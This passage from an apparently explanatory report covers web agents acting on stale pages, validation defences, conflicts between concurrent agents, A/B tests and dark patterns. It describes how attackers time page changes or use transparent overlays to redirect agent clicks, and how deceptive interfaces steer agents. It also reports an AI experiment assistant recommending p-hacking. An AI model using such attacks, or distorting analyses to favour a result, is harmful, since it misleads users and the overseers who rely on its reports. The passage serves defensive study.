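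The three agents that passed the layout cases act on page elements. They tell the browser which button or link to click, using an identifier in the page's code, so the click still reaches a button that an advertisement has pushed down the page. If the button disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. An agent that works by coordinates might click 400 pixels across and 300 down, and the browser delivers the click to whatever is there. How an agent acts matters more here than what it reads. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, and it failed every case.

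Acting on elements doesn't help with the ticket, because the Buy button is still the same element when the price rises from 500 dollars to 700. The agent presses the button it intended to press but buys at a price it would have refused.

### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defence is to check the page for changes as late as possible, just before the agent acts. When the agent takes its snapshot, two tools built into the browser start recording changes, and they continue while the model reasons. One records edits to the page's structure, attributes and text, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements. If they have recorded no changes by the time of the check, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system cancels the action and alerts the user.

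A sample agent from OpenAI had failed all 14 cases without validation. With validation added, the agent ran each case ten times, and a case counted as a failure if the agent went wrong in any run. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. A prompt warning the agent about page updates made no measurable difference, since the model still acted on an old snapshot. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model typically spent 5 to 15 seconds reasoning.

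A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the validation and the action. An attacker who controls the page could try to time a change to fall inside it. If the agent's reasoning time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds, the attacker's best chance of success in a simplified model is

$$\frac{w}{b-a}$$

With reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the attacker's theoretical success rate is 2.6%. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues' attacker did worse, succeeding in 2 of 1,000 trials when it always changed the page after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it picked a random moment.

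A failure rate of zero here means that the agent never took the wrong action, not that it finished the task. Cancelling the submission of an expired code, for example, doesn't log the user in. The system also cancels actions over changes that don't matter, such as a refreshed advertisement or an updated widget. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these unnecessary cancellations but don't report how often they happen. If the price of a kettle dropped from $38 to $37 during the gap, the system would stop the purchase just as it would if the price rose to $45. A more selective check would have to identify which values the user's instructions depend on.

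Xu tested a check that compares screenshots instead. It cancels a click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed, or if a new window has opened with a suspicious title. The check took less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials. It stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, including some in which a hidden window appeared over an order button after the screenshot. However, it caught only 1 of 45 attacks that used a transparent layer on the web page, and unrelated flicker in the browser triggered that detection.

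Xu's attacker can already run programs on the user's computer, which is far more power than a shop has. The tests that found no false alarms also used a desktop where little else was changing. A 300-by-250-pixel advertisement covers 3.6% of a typical 1920-by-1080 screen, so one new ad would probably trigger a false alarm and stop the agent.

Neither method detects a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page. They can also miss a deceptive pop-up, which may be there from the start and so involve no change. Attaching a condition to the action would work better for the server's price. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a description of the expected page, and carry it out only if the page still matches. A shop could do the same with orders by accepting "buy this kettle if the total is at most 40 dollars" as a single request.

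### Thinking longer or acting in time

Longer reasoning can improve a decision, but it also leaves more time for a page or file to change before the agent acts. Many benchmarks don't show the effect of this delay. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) observes that using a live application doesn't by itself determine what happens to the task's clock while the agent computes. MiniWoB++, an early set of small web tasks, reduced the reward as time passed, but most later publications dropped this penalty.

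Wen and colleagues tested agents in games that keep running while the agents think. The performance of agents that planned at length collapsed when time was short. Reactive agents, which had to choose a move within each time step, kept up at every speed, but their score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

Wen and colleagues then tested AgileThinker, a design that runs two models in parallel. One model plans without interruption, while the other chooses each move using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hardest games, and 0.58 under the time pressure that had reduced the planning agents' score to 0.05.

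Newer models face the same trade-off. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used six games to compare GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

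Speed alone wasn't enough. One model responded in a quarter of a second but scored only 7.42, and the best of the 13 models tested scored 16.62. Pan and colleagues got higher scores by moving the slow reasoning to the time between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Jev's average score rose to 24.19 without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

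Delay can also shift the relative advantage between agents, as *ROAR* (2026) showed with a benchmark based on multiplayer shooting games. Every model's average score fell under real-time constraints, with the largest drop in cooperative play.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play games that keep running while it reasons. Their most relevant change was to add each new game state to the model's context during its reasoning, so that it could revise a plan before acting. In Snake, with the game advancing every 200 tokens, a model trained on paused games earned a reward of 0.16. Training on running games raised this to 0.56, and adding new states during reasoning raised it to 0.94.

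With the same two changes, the reward at 50 tokens per step reached only 0.60. Gradually increasing the time pressure during training raised it to 0.85.

Shops are more forgiving than these games because visitors can usually take their time on a page. Auctions, scarce stock and expiring codes are more like the games. Giving an agent new observations while it reasons could still help on ordinary pages. If it learned of a price change halfway through, it could reconsider the purchase instead of having it cancelled at the end.

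### When two agents write to the same file

Another agent may change the state. Suppose a household has two shopping agents and keeps its remaining budget in a shared file. Agent A is buying a kettle for 38 dollars, and agent B is buying a toaster for 45 dollars.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Budget in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 s | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 8 s | buys the kettle, writes 62 | | 62 |
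| 11 s | | buys the toaster, writes 55 | 55 |

The file should now contain 17, but it contains 55, because agent B subtracted 45 from the 100 it had read and so erased agent A's update. Database researchers call this a lost update. A third agent that reads 55 could then buy a 50-dollar blender, bringing total spending to 133 dollars on a budget of 100.

Ordinary programs can lose updates too, but agents leave much more time for it to happen. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a model reasons for seconds or minutes, while reads and writes take milliseconds. They also describe a failure in which no work is overwritten. One coding agent reads a file containing a function named `f_A` and starts writing a program that uses it, while another agent renames the function `func_A`. Both agents finish their tasks correctly, but the new program calls a function that no longer exists.

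Conflicts between coding agents are common in public projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tried to merge 747 pairs of simultaneous code changes proposed by agents. The text conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and in 41.7% of pairs from different agents. These figures cover only conflicts that a merging tool can detect, so they would not include a case where one change renames a function and the other still calls it by its old name.

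### A measured failure on a live system

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on Kubernetes, which runs software services across a group of machines. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its software. A faulty update had put three services on a bad image, and agent A had to find and repair all the affected services. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of them, called geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of live traffic, and this one had to use the same image as geo.

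1. At the start, agent A lists the services and finds three that need repair.
2. At 4.5 seconds, agent B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, agent B creates the canary from that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repairs the three services on its list. The canary wasn't there when A made the list, so it keeps the bad image.

Both agents reported success. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the incident. No alarm fired because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

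Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided the problem. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair. Databases have a standard of correctness for this called serializability, which requires concurrent tasks to produce the same result as running them one at a time in some order.

The fault came from what the agents read. Giving them separate services to write to wouldn't have helped, because agent A already changed only existing services and agent B created only a new one.

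### Locks, separate copies, checks and repairs

A lock makes other agents wait. In the household example, agent A would lock the budget file before reading it and unlock it after writing 62. Agent B would then read 62 and write 17. The drawback is that other agents must also wait while the agent holding the lock reasons.

Locks can also cause agents to block each other. In the canary case, each agent held a lock that the other needed, and after about 16 seconds neither could continue. The system cancelled agent B's work and restarted it, so the whole job took slightly longer than it would have if the agents had run one at a time.

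Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on this case and nine others, each with two agents and ten trials. One method, "cancel and restart", lets both agents run freely and makes one start over if their work conflicts.

| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary's final image | Average speed over ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | good | 1.00× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad | about 1.5× |
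| Locks | 53.1 s | good | 1.04× |
| Cancel and restart | 63.7 s | good | 0.93× |
| Selective repair | 32.8 s | good | 1.4× |

Without coordination, the agents reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. Lyu and colleagues built all ten cases to produce conflicts, so this figure does not estimate how often agents conflict in normal work. The cases do show that the standard remedies become inefficient when a task takes minutes. Cancelling and restarting used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, because the model had to repeat its reasoning.

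Agents don't have to wait for each other if each works on its own copy of a project. Programmers often create these copies with Git, a version control system, and merge them later. Yang and colleagues cite a system in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents that shared one copy without controls.

The difficulty comes in merging the copies. In the budget example, the tool would find 62 in one copy and 55 in the other, but neither copy would contain the correct figure, 17. The tool could merge the renamed function without warning, because the two agents edited different files. As Lyu and colleagues point out, nobody can copy a running cluster and merge the copy back later.

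*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that keeps all the agents in one workspace and checks each write. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. If any of those files has changed by the time the agent writes, STORM rejects the write and returns the new content. Agent B's attempt to write 55 would fail, and B would then see 62 and write 17. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

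The evaluation of STORM used 16 Python projects from which most of the working code had been removed. Four agents, directed by a manager, had to replace the missing code so that the projects passed their original tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average pass rate per project was 82.5% with STORM, 63.8% with separate Git copies and 66.4% with a single agent. STORM's lead over separate copies was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another (70.9% versus 36.3%).

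However, STORM cost about $6.30 per percentage point of tests passed, compared with $8.60 for separate copies and $3.20 for a single agent. With two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent had a higher average pass rate per project than STORM, although STORM passed more tests in total. STORM beat separate copies with all three models, so the evidence for early checks is stronger than the evidence for using several agents.

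*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applied a similar check to agents that write plans in ordinary language. Four agents each designed one part of a data system and read the other three parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes relied on a part that had changed since the agent read it. With the check, none of 638 did, because the system rejected the stale writes and the agents tried again.

Reducing stale writes doesn't necessarily improve the agents' work. In another of Khan's experiments, each agent again had its own document, and an AI judge found the results coherent whether the agents had read current or outdated versions.

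When all the agents wrote to one shared text, the check made the results worse overall. Without it, each write replaced the others made at the same step, so only 10 of 40 contributions survived. With it, all 40 survived, but the median run took 131 seconds instead of 38. In a related test of shared writing, the judge found contradictions in every text produced with the check, which kept contributions that disagreed, and in 85.6% of those produced without it.

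The check also depends on knowing what an agent has read. In one coding workload, Khan found that 74% of agents' references to shared documents did not appear in the web requests for that step. A log of the whole session recovers many of these, but Khan estimates that it still covers less than 70% of what the agents used.

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, uses selective repair. It notifies an agent of what has changed and lets the agent decide what to redo. In the canary case, agent A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent notified agent B that the image had changed. B kept the rest of its work and replaced the canary's image with a single command. B finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change, whereas recovery by cancelling and restarting had taken about 29 seconds.

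Agents that notify each other of every change could keep reacting forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and the other must set $y$ to half of $x$. If each agent recalculates whenever the other makes a change, the numbers keep shrinking. To prevent this, CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and sends notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets $x$ to 4, the second sets $y$ to 2, and both stop. When writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent reverses them with undo commands prepared in advance and applies them again in the right order.

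Over the ten cases, selective repair used 15% more tokens than running one agent at a time. It also relies on the agent to judge whether a notification matters, and agents misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials.

This method works poorly for purchases because CoAgent can't undo a payment. It delays actions it can't undo until every agent ranked earlier has finished, which removes most of the speed gain. CoAgent also requires every agent to act through its tools, as STORM does for file edits. A company can impose that on its own agents, but a shopping agent can't impose it on a shop's pricing software or other customers' agents.

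## Websites that run experiments on their visitors

When a shop runs an A/B test, a visiting agent becomes one of the test's subjects, usually without the shop or the agent's user knowing. The test determines which page the agent sees, and the agent's actions then count toward the result.

### How a test picks a winner

The site gives each new visitor an identifier, usually stored in a cookie, a small file that the browser keeps. A formula turns the identifier and the test's name into a number from 0 to 99. In an even split, visitors with numbers below 50 get version A and the rest get version B. Within a test, the same identifier always produces the same number, so returning visitors see the same version as long as they keep the cookie.

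The site records which version each visitor saw and whether they bought anything. When the test ends, it compares the conversion rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two groups, which contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ visitors:

$$z = \frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \dfrac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}}$$

The denominator estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. If 500 of 10,000 visitors buy on version A and 580 of 10,000 buy on version B, $z$ is 2.5. Testers commonly accept a difference when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. Here the shop would adopt version B for everyone.

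A bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward better-performing versions while the experiment is still running. A simple one, epsilon-greedy, picks a version at random for a small share of visitors, say 10%, and shows everyone else the version with the best conversion rate so far. With two versions, the leader gets 95% of the traffic. Another, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each version's average conversion rate. The bonus is larger for versions that few visitors have seen, so the algorithm keeps showing them until it has enough data.

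A bandit algorithm loses fewer sales to a weak version than an even split does, but early on, a single purchase can change which version most visitors see. Suppose 5 of 100 visitors have bought on version A and 4 of 90 on version B. If the next visitor is an agent that happens to get version B and buys, B's rate rises from 4.4% to 5.5%, passing A's 5%, and the algorithm starts showing B to 95% of visitors.

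### One version looks like the whole site

An agent can't tell from the page that it is looking at version B. If a user asks whether the shop includes delivery in its prices, the agent will answer from the version it saw. Another copy of the agent, with the same instructions, may see the other version and give the opposite answer.

The version of a site that a visitor sees can also change between visits. *Do Price Ranges Increase Click-throughs?* (2016) describes a website experiment in which visitors who accounted for 22% of traffic landed in both groups, perhaps because they had cleared their cookies. An agent that starts every task in a fresh browser has no cookies from earlier visits, so the site assigns it to a group again each time.

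Website experiments are a problem for agents that save a procedure that worked and reuse it later. If $k$ independent tests affect the pages along the way, each with two equally likely versions, the chance that the next visit brings the same combination is $2^{-k}$, or about 3% with five tests. Most differences will be harmless, such as a new button colour, but a version that moves the delivery options to a separate page can break a saved sequence of clicks. Keeping cookies between visits would make the site more consistent for the agent, but the agent would then not see the other versions.

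### Instacart's price tests

The best documented case of shoppers seeing different versions involves prices on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative investigated these prices with the non-profit Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union, and published the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In five tests, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 provided data complete enough to use.

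About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway store in Washington, D.C. cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

The shoppers were people, but the figures suggest what agents would have seen. A box of crackers in the Seattle store cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. If Instacart had independently assigned prices to two copies of an agent in those proportions, the copies would have seen different prices 55% of the time. An agent comparing Instacart with another shop could find either one cheaper, depending on the price it was assigned.

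Discounts varied too. Every shopper at one store paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out original price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An agent looking for the biggest discount would have rated the same purchase differently depending on which original price it was shown.

Groundwork Collaborative found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, income, gender, race or past use of Instacart. That fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store, and used no personal data to set item prices. Instacart also rejected the term "dynamic pricing", saying the prices didn't respond to supply or demand.

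The two sides disagree more sharply about the cost. The investigators estimated that a 7% difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. Instacart objected that this treats short, random tests on one unusual basket as a permanent effect. The objection is fair for a typical household, because the estimate compares paying the high price all year with paying the low price all year, and a household that the system keeps reassigning would pay each price some of the time.

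Instacart had offered the service since 2023. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped all item price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the investigation came out. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts on Instacart, so two shoppers may get different offers.

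New York's attorney general followed up by asking Instacart for information on 8 January 2026, and California's announced a wider investigation of individualized prices on 27 January (*Amidst uncertainty from FTC states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing*). In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices (FTC, 2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) includes Instacart and Target, and notes that the orders are part of a market study, not a finding that any company broke the law.

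### How agents can change the result

A test can also mislead the shop if agents and people react differently to the same page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) altered shopping pages before agents saw them and found that 17 models reacted strongly to prices, ratings, the order of products and nudges. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents sent to Amazon as simulated shoppers responded to a design change in the same direction as people. The agents still differed from people in how much they explored and how efficiently they shopped.

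A hypothetical test shows what a disagreement could do. People buy on 5.0% of visits to version A and 4.6% of visits to version B. Agents buy on 10% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B, perhaps because B has a simpler checkout form. If agents make up 10% of visits, the shop sees these rates:

$$A: \; 0.9 \times 5.0\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$$

$$B: \; 0.9 \times 4.6\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 6.14\%$$

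Version B wins, although people buy more on version A. If $d_p$ is people's preference for A in percentage points and $d_a$ is agents' preference for B, the result flips when the agents' share of visits passes

$$s^* = \frac{d_p}{d_p + d_a} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 10} \approx 3.8\%$$

The threshold depends heavily on the gap between the agents' rates. If the gap were 1 point instead of 10, agents would have to make up 29% of visits. If they made up only 1% of visits, the gap would have to be about 40 points.

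It is hard to say how close real shops are to such a threshold. Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail* puts AI at less than 1% of retailers' total traffic. The much larger figures in circulation measure other things. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots, but that count covers all bots, including crawlers that collect text and never shop. The article also reports that, according to the security firm HUMAN, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but their current share can't be calculated without the starting level.

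There is no field evidence that AI agents have led a shop to choose the wrong version. *A/B Testing, Bots, and the New Normal*, by the web security vendor Peakhour, asserts that agents have skewed tests, but its example of a 30% improvement that fails to materialize is hypothetical. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of the social network Moltbook, warns that unidentified agents could lead platforms to wrong conclusions when they compare recommendation models. It infers this from how agents behaved on Moltbook, not from a live test.

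*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a test in which the new version slowed down one country's site. Ordinary bots on that site slowed down too, so the filter began to miss many of them, and the new version's group ended up with extra visits. An automatic check detected the imbalance. The same check might not catch the kettle shop's problem, because agents there could be equally common in both groups and still change which version wins.

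### When an agent's purchase reflects its user's preference

Version B brings in 614 purchases per 10,000 visits and version A brings in 550, so a shop that only wants more sales from its current mix of visitors should choose B. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that people prefer B.

Whether the agents' purchases should count as their users' preferences depends on what version B changed. Suppose users have told their agents which kettle to buy, and half of the agents that try to pay on version A get stuck on a drop-down menu. If version B fixes the menu, more users get the kettle they asked for, and the shop has no good reason to ignore those purchases. But if B adds a "bestseller" badge and the agents buy kettles that their users would have turned down, the extra sales measure a weakness of the model. Conversion rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, but later returns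 and complaints could help.

A thousand visits by copies of one model give the shop less information than a thousand visits by different people, because the copies may all share the same quirk. The formula for $z$ assumes independent visitors, so it would overstate the evidence from the copies. An update to the model could also suddenly reverse the agents' preference.

Reporting results for people and agents separately would avoid much of this trouble. The shop could also give each group the version that suits it. Both approaches require the shop to know which visitors are agents.

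### Telling agents from people

The usual way to filter out bots relies on what visitors disclose about themselves. Every browser sends a line of text called a User-Agent header, which names the browser and its version. According to Optimizely's *Filter bot and spider traffic from results*, the testing platform compares this header with an industry list of known bots, updated monthly, and drops any matches from the results, though the bots still receive a version of the page.

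Filtering out bots by their request headers catches crawlers that identify themselves, but many AI agents run in an ordinary browser and send an ordinary header. Agents can also sign their requests cryptographically, through a system called Web Bot Auth, but only if their developers choose to. When the filter does catch agents, their failures are left out of the results, so a version of the page that no agent can use may win the test without anyone at the site noticing.

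Websites can identify agents more reliably by their behaviour. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven browsing agents each completed 1,000 trials of booking a flight, shopping or using a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. Some agents pasted whole passages into text fields. Others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys, far faster and more regularly than any student. Many jumped down the page instead of scrolling smoothly.

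Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the seven agents and the students apart, and scored it on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 using only browser characteristics, such as screen size and fonts, and 0.999 using behaviour. It made no errors using both. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

A shop would probably do worse than this. The study collected 546 human sessions and held back a fifth of its data for testing, so the test behind the perfect score included only roughly 109 human sessions. The true rate at which the classifier mistakes people for agents could therefore be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, in a shop where agents make 100 of every 10,000 visits, the classifier would mislabel 267 people, more than twice the number of agents. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered few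 agents and tasks, and that future agents may behave more like people. An agent's developer could, for example, add random pauses between keystrokes.

A site that can recognize agents can exclude them from its statistics, block them, charge them for access, give them a simpler page or show them different prices. An agent has no direct way to notice that it is being treated differently, since a higher price for agents looks like any other high price. Detecting the difference requires audits that compare matched visits by agents and people.

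### When the versions learn from each other's data

An A/B test can compare two fixed pages or two algorithms that keep learning, such as two ways of recommending products. If both algorithms train on the same pool of data, each affects how well the other performs. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2024).

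Suppose one algorithm, the explorer, includes new kettles among those it shows, while another, the copier, shows only kettles that already sell well. For each algorithm, purchases per 1,000 visits are the sum of a base rate and a bonus for what it has learned. The copier's base rate is 11 and the explorer's is 10, because some new kettles sell poorly. Data from the explorer's users adds a bonus of 6, and data from the copier's users adds 2.

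If the shop used only the explorer, it would get $10 + 6 = 16$ purchases per 1,000 visits. With only the copier, it would get $11 + 2 = 13$. In an ordinary test, each algorithm serves half the visitors and both learn from the combined data, which adds 4 purchases per 1,000 visits for each. The explorer then gets $10 + 4 = 14$ and the copier $11 + 4 = 15$, so the copier wins the test even though the shop would sell more using only the explorer.

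Brennan and colleagues derive the size of this error in a model of the same kind. If $W$ is how strongly other users' data affects the average user's recommendations, and data from each algorithm helps both equally, an ordinary test overstates the benefit of switching from algorithm 0 to algorithm 1 by about

$$W\,(\gamma_0 - \gamma_1)$$

Here $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are the values of the data that the two algorithms generate. With the explorer as algorithm 0 and $W = 1$, the error is $6 - 2 = 4$, so the copier appears to be better by 1 when it is actually worse by 3.

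Three designs reduce the error. A cluster-randomized test assigns whole groups of similar users to the same algorithm, so most of the data useful to each algorithm comes from its own users. A data-diverted test trains each algorithm only on its own users' data. A co-diverted test also splits the products, so each algorithm can recommend only half of them. The table applies the designs to the kettle example, assuming that a quarter of the useful data crosses between clusters and that losing half the products hurts both algorithms equally.

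| Design | Explorer's lead over the copier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | −1 | shared data |
| Clusters | 2 | less precise, and some data still crosses |
| Separate data | 1 | each algorithm learns from half the data |
| Separate data and products | 1 | half the data and half the products |
| True difference | 3 | |

Clusters do best here because so little data crosses between them. But in Brennan and colleagues' simulation, with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three designs reduced the error, and at the main setting splitting both users and items generally worked best and clusters worked least well. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated nearly tenfold how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations.

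Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this bias on a recommender system with millions of users. In a 25% test that assigned whole countries to either the new algorithm or the old one, the new algorithm showed users more recently published content. Users in countries that kept the old algorithm also engaged more with recent content if their country's tastes overlapped with those of the countries that got the new one. The most likely explanation is that the old algorithm had learned from the new one's data. Brennan and colleagues caution that this is a correlation from a before-and-after comparison, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is.

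A biased test can still pick the better algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when this happens for several bandit algorithms. If one algorithm does worse from exploring too much, sharing data doesn't change which one wins, because that algorithm still shows poor options to its own users and the test records the results.

If the worse algorithm explores too little, the test picks the wrong one. A greedy algorithm always shows the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can drop the best kettle after a few unlucky visits and never try it again, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of visitors, $T$. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps exploring, the other algorithm's trials correct the mistake, and the greedy algorithm's losses stay below a constant while the exploring algorithm's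 losses grow like $\log T$. The greedy algorithm therefore does better in the test, although it would do far worse if the shop used it for everyone. Policy regret exposes the same kind of error because it accounts for the data that each algorithm would have generated on its own.

Companies already introduce changes by increasing the new version's share of traffic in stages, and Li and colleagues propose using these stages as a check. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, it is probably the wrong algorithm to choose. In the kettle example, raising the copier's share from 50% to 80% reduces average purchases from 14.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 visits, even though the copier still beats the explorer by 1 purchase per 1,000 visits at each stage. The check adds little work, but other changes in the shop during those weeks, such as a holiday sale, could hide the fall.

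### AI agents that run the tests

In 2026, companies reported also using AI agents to run experiments. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in which agents propose changes to the recommender system, write the code, launch A/B tests and learn from the results. In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 10 launch-ready changes from 374 ideas and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. Human reviewers still check proposals, and a change fails if it harms protected measures called guardrails.

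Another system at Kuaishou reads the results of each test and chooses the settings for the next. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, give the score that it uses to compare versions:

$$U = \sum_{j} w_j\, \Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \max(0, -\Delta_k)$$

The first sum adds up changes $\Delta_j$ in the measures that the company wants to improve, weighted by importance $w_j$. The second subtracts a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for every guardrail that falls. The system discounts changes that the data support only weakly. It raised the value of sales through shopping carts by 4.829% without lowering any guardrail. The score doesn't penalize harms that no guardrail measures. If a new version made visiting agents buy things their users didn't want, the system would record the purchases as a gain and build on them in the next round.

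Meta gives its agent a smaller role. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieves and checks results but leaves launch decisions to people. The model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code computes every number in its results. Requests to fetch results make up 45% of the total, far more than requests for the automated decisions its builders first imagined.

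Correct numbers didn't prevent bad statistics. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant. It suggested removing days with unfavourable results, for example. Some employees asked for this directly, by requesting any seven-day period in which their version came out ahead. If a team tests a useless change on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

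$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Those comparisons might once have taken an analyst hours, but the agent returns each in seconds. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for such searches, and for cases where a team excluded days or extended a test after seeing the results. They hold that people can look anywhere when debugging, but should base a launch decision on the measures and duration they set before the test began. They don't report how often the agent recommended p-hacking, or whether the audits have made it rarer.

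## Deceptive interfaces and how often they steer web agents

The kettle shop's late delivery charge misled the agent, although nobody designed it to. Other pages mislead on purpose. A dark pattern is an interface design meant to steer users into choices they did not intend. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, add that a dark pattern is part of the site itself, unlike a phishing message, and that poor design counts only if someone meant it to mislead.

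A 2024 review by the FTC and international consumer protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined, and more than one on 67% (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

Cuvin and colleagues sort dark patterns into six categories. They adapted these from a 2019 scheme by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, merging its urgency and scarcity categories.

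- Sneaking adds a cost or a product without asking. For example, a shop preselects premium delivery for the kettle. The agent pays for it if it overlooks the tick or never takes the extra step of removing it.
- Urgency creates time pressure with a countdown or a message such as "only two left". It can push the agent towards one kettle or lead it to decide with less reasoning.
- Misdirection uses wording or visual emphasis to make one choice look right. A double negative, for example, can lead an agent to share data that it was trying to protect.
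- Social proof presents the supposed behaviour of other customers, such as "31 people are viewing this". An agent looking for the best kettle may count that in the kettle's favour.
- Obstruction makes an unprofitable choice harder. If a shop hides one kettle's price behind several pages, the agent may settle for a kettle whose price it can see.
- Forced action presents an unrelated step as necessary, such as creating an account before paying. The agent complies because it doesn't find the way round.

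### The DECEPTICON tests

DECEPTICON is a set of 700 web tasks, each with a dark pattern. Language models generated 1,990 candidate tasks on invented shopping, booking and information sites, and human checkers kept 600 of them. The other 100 tasks use archived copies of real sites. In a typical task, an agent has 15 steps to buy a bouquet for under 30 dollars from a site that preselects premium shipping. An agent can finish every task without triggering its dark pattern.

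Cuvin and colleagues score whether the agent reached the user's goal separately from whether the deceptive pattern took effect. An agent that buys the right bouquet with the unwanted shipping counts towards both scores. Each generated task also has a control version without the pattern. Agents completed at least 98.7% of these controls, so the underlying tasks were easy for them.

With the patterns present, the agents completed only 20% to 37% of the generated tasks. The patterns took effect in 78.5% of attempts by GPT-4o, the most affected model, and in 59.6% of attempts by OpenAI's o3, the least affected. On the copies of real sites, they took effect in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts.

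Two hundred people did the same tasks without knowing about the patterns. The patterns took effect in 31.0% of their attempts on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. People completed 81.0% of the tasks on the generated sites, so in at least 12% of attempts there, the person completed the task and the pattern also took effect.

| Category | Pattern took effect on agents (range over six agents) | Pattern took effect on people |
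|---|---|---|
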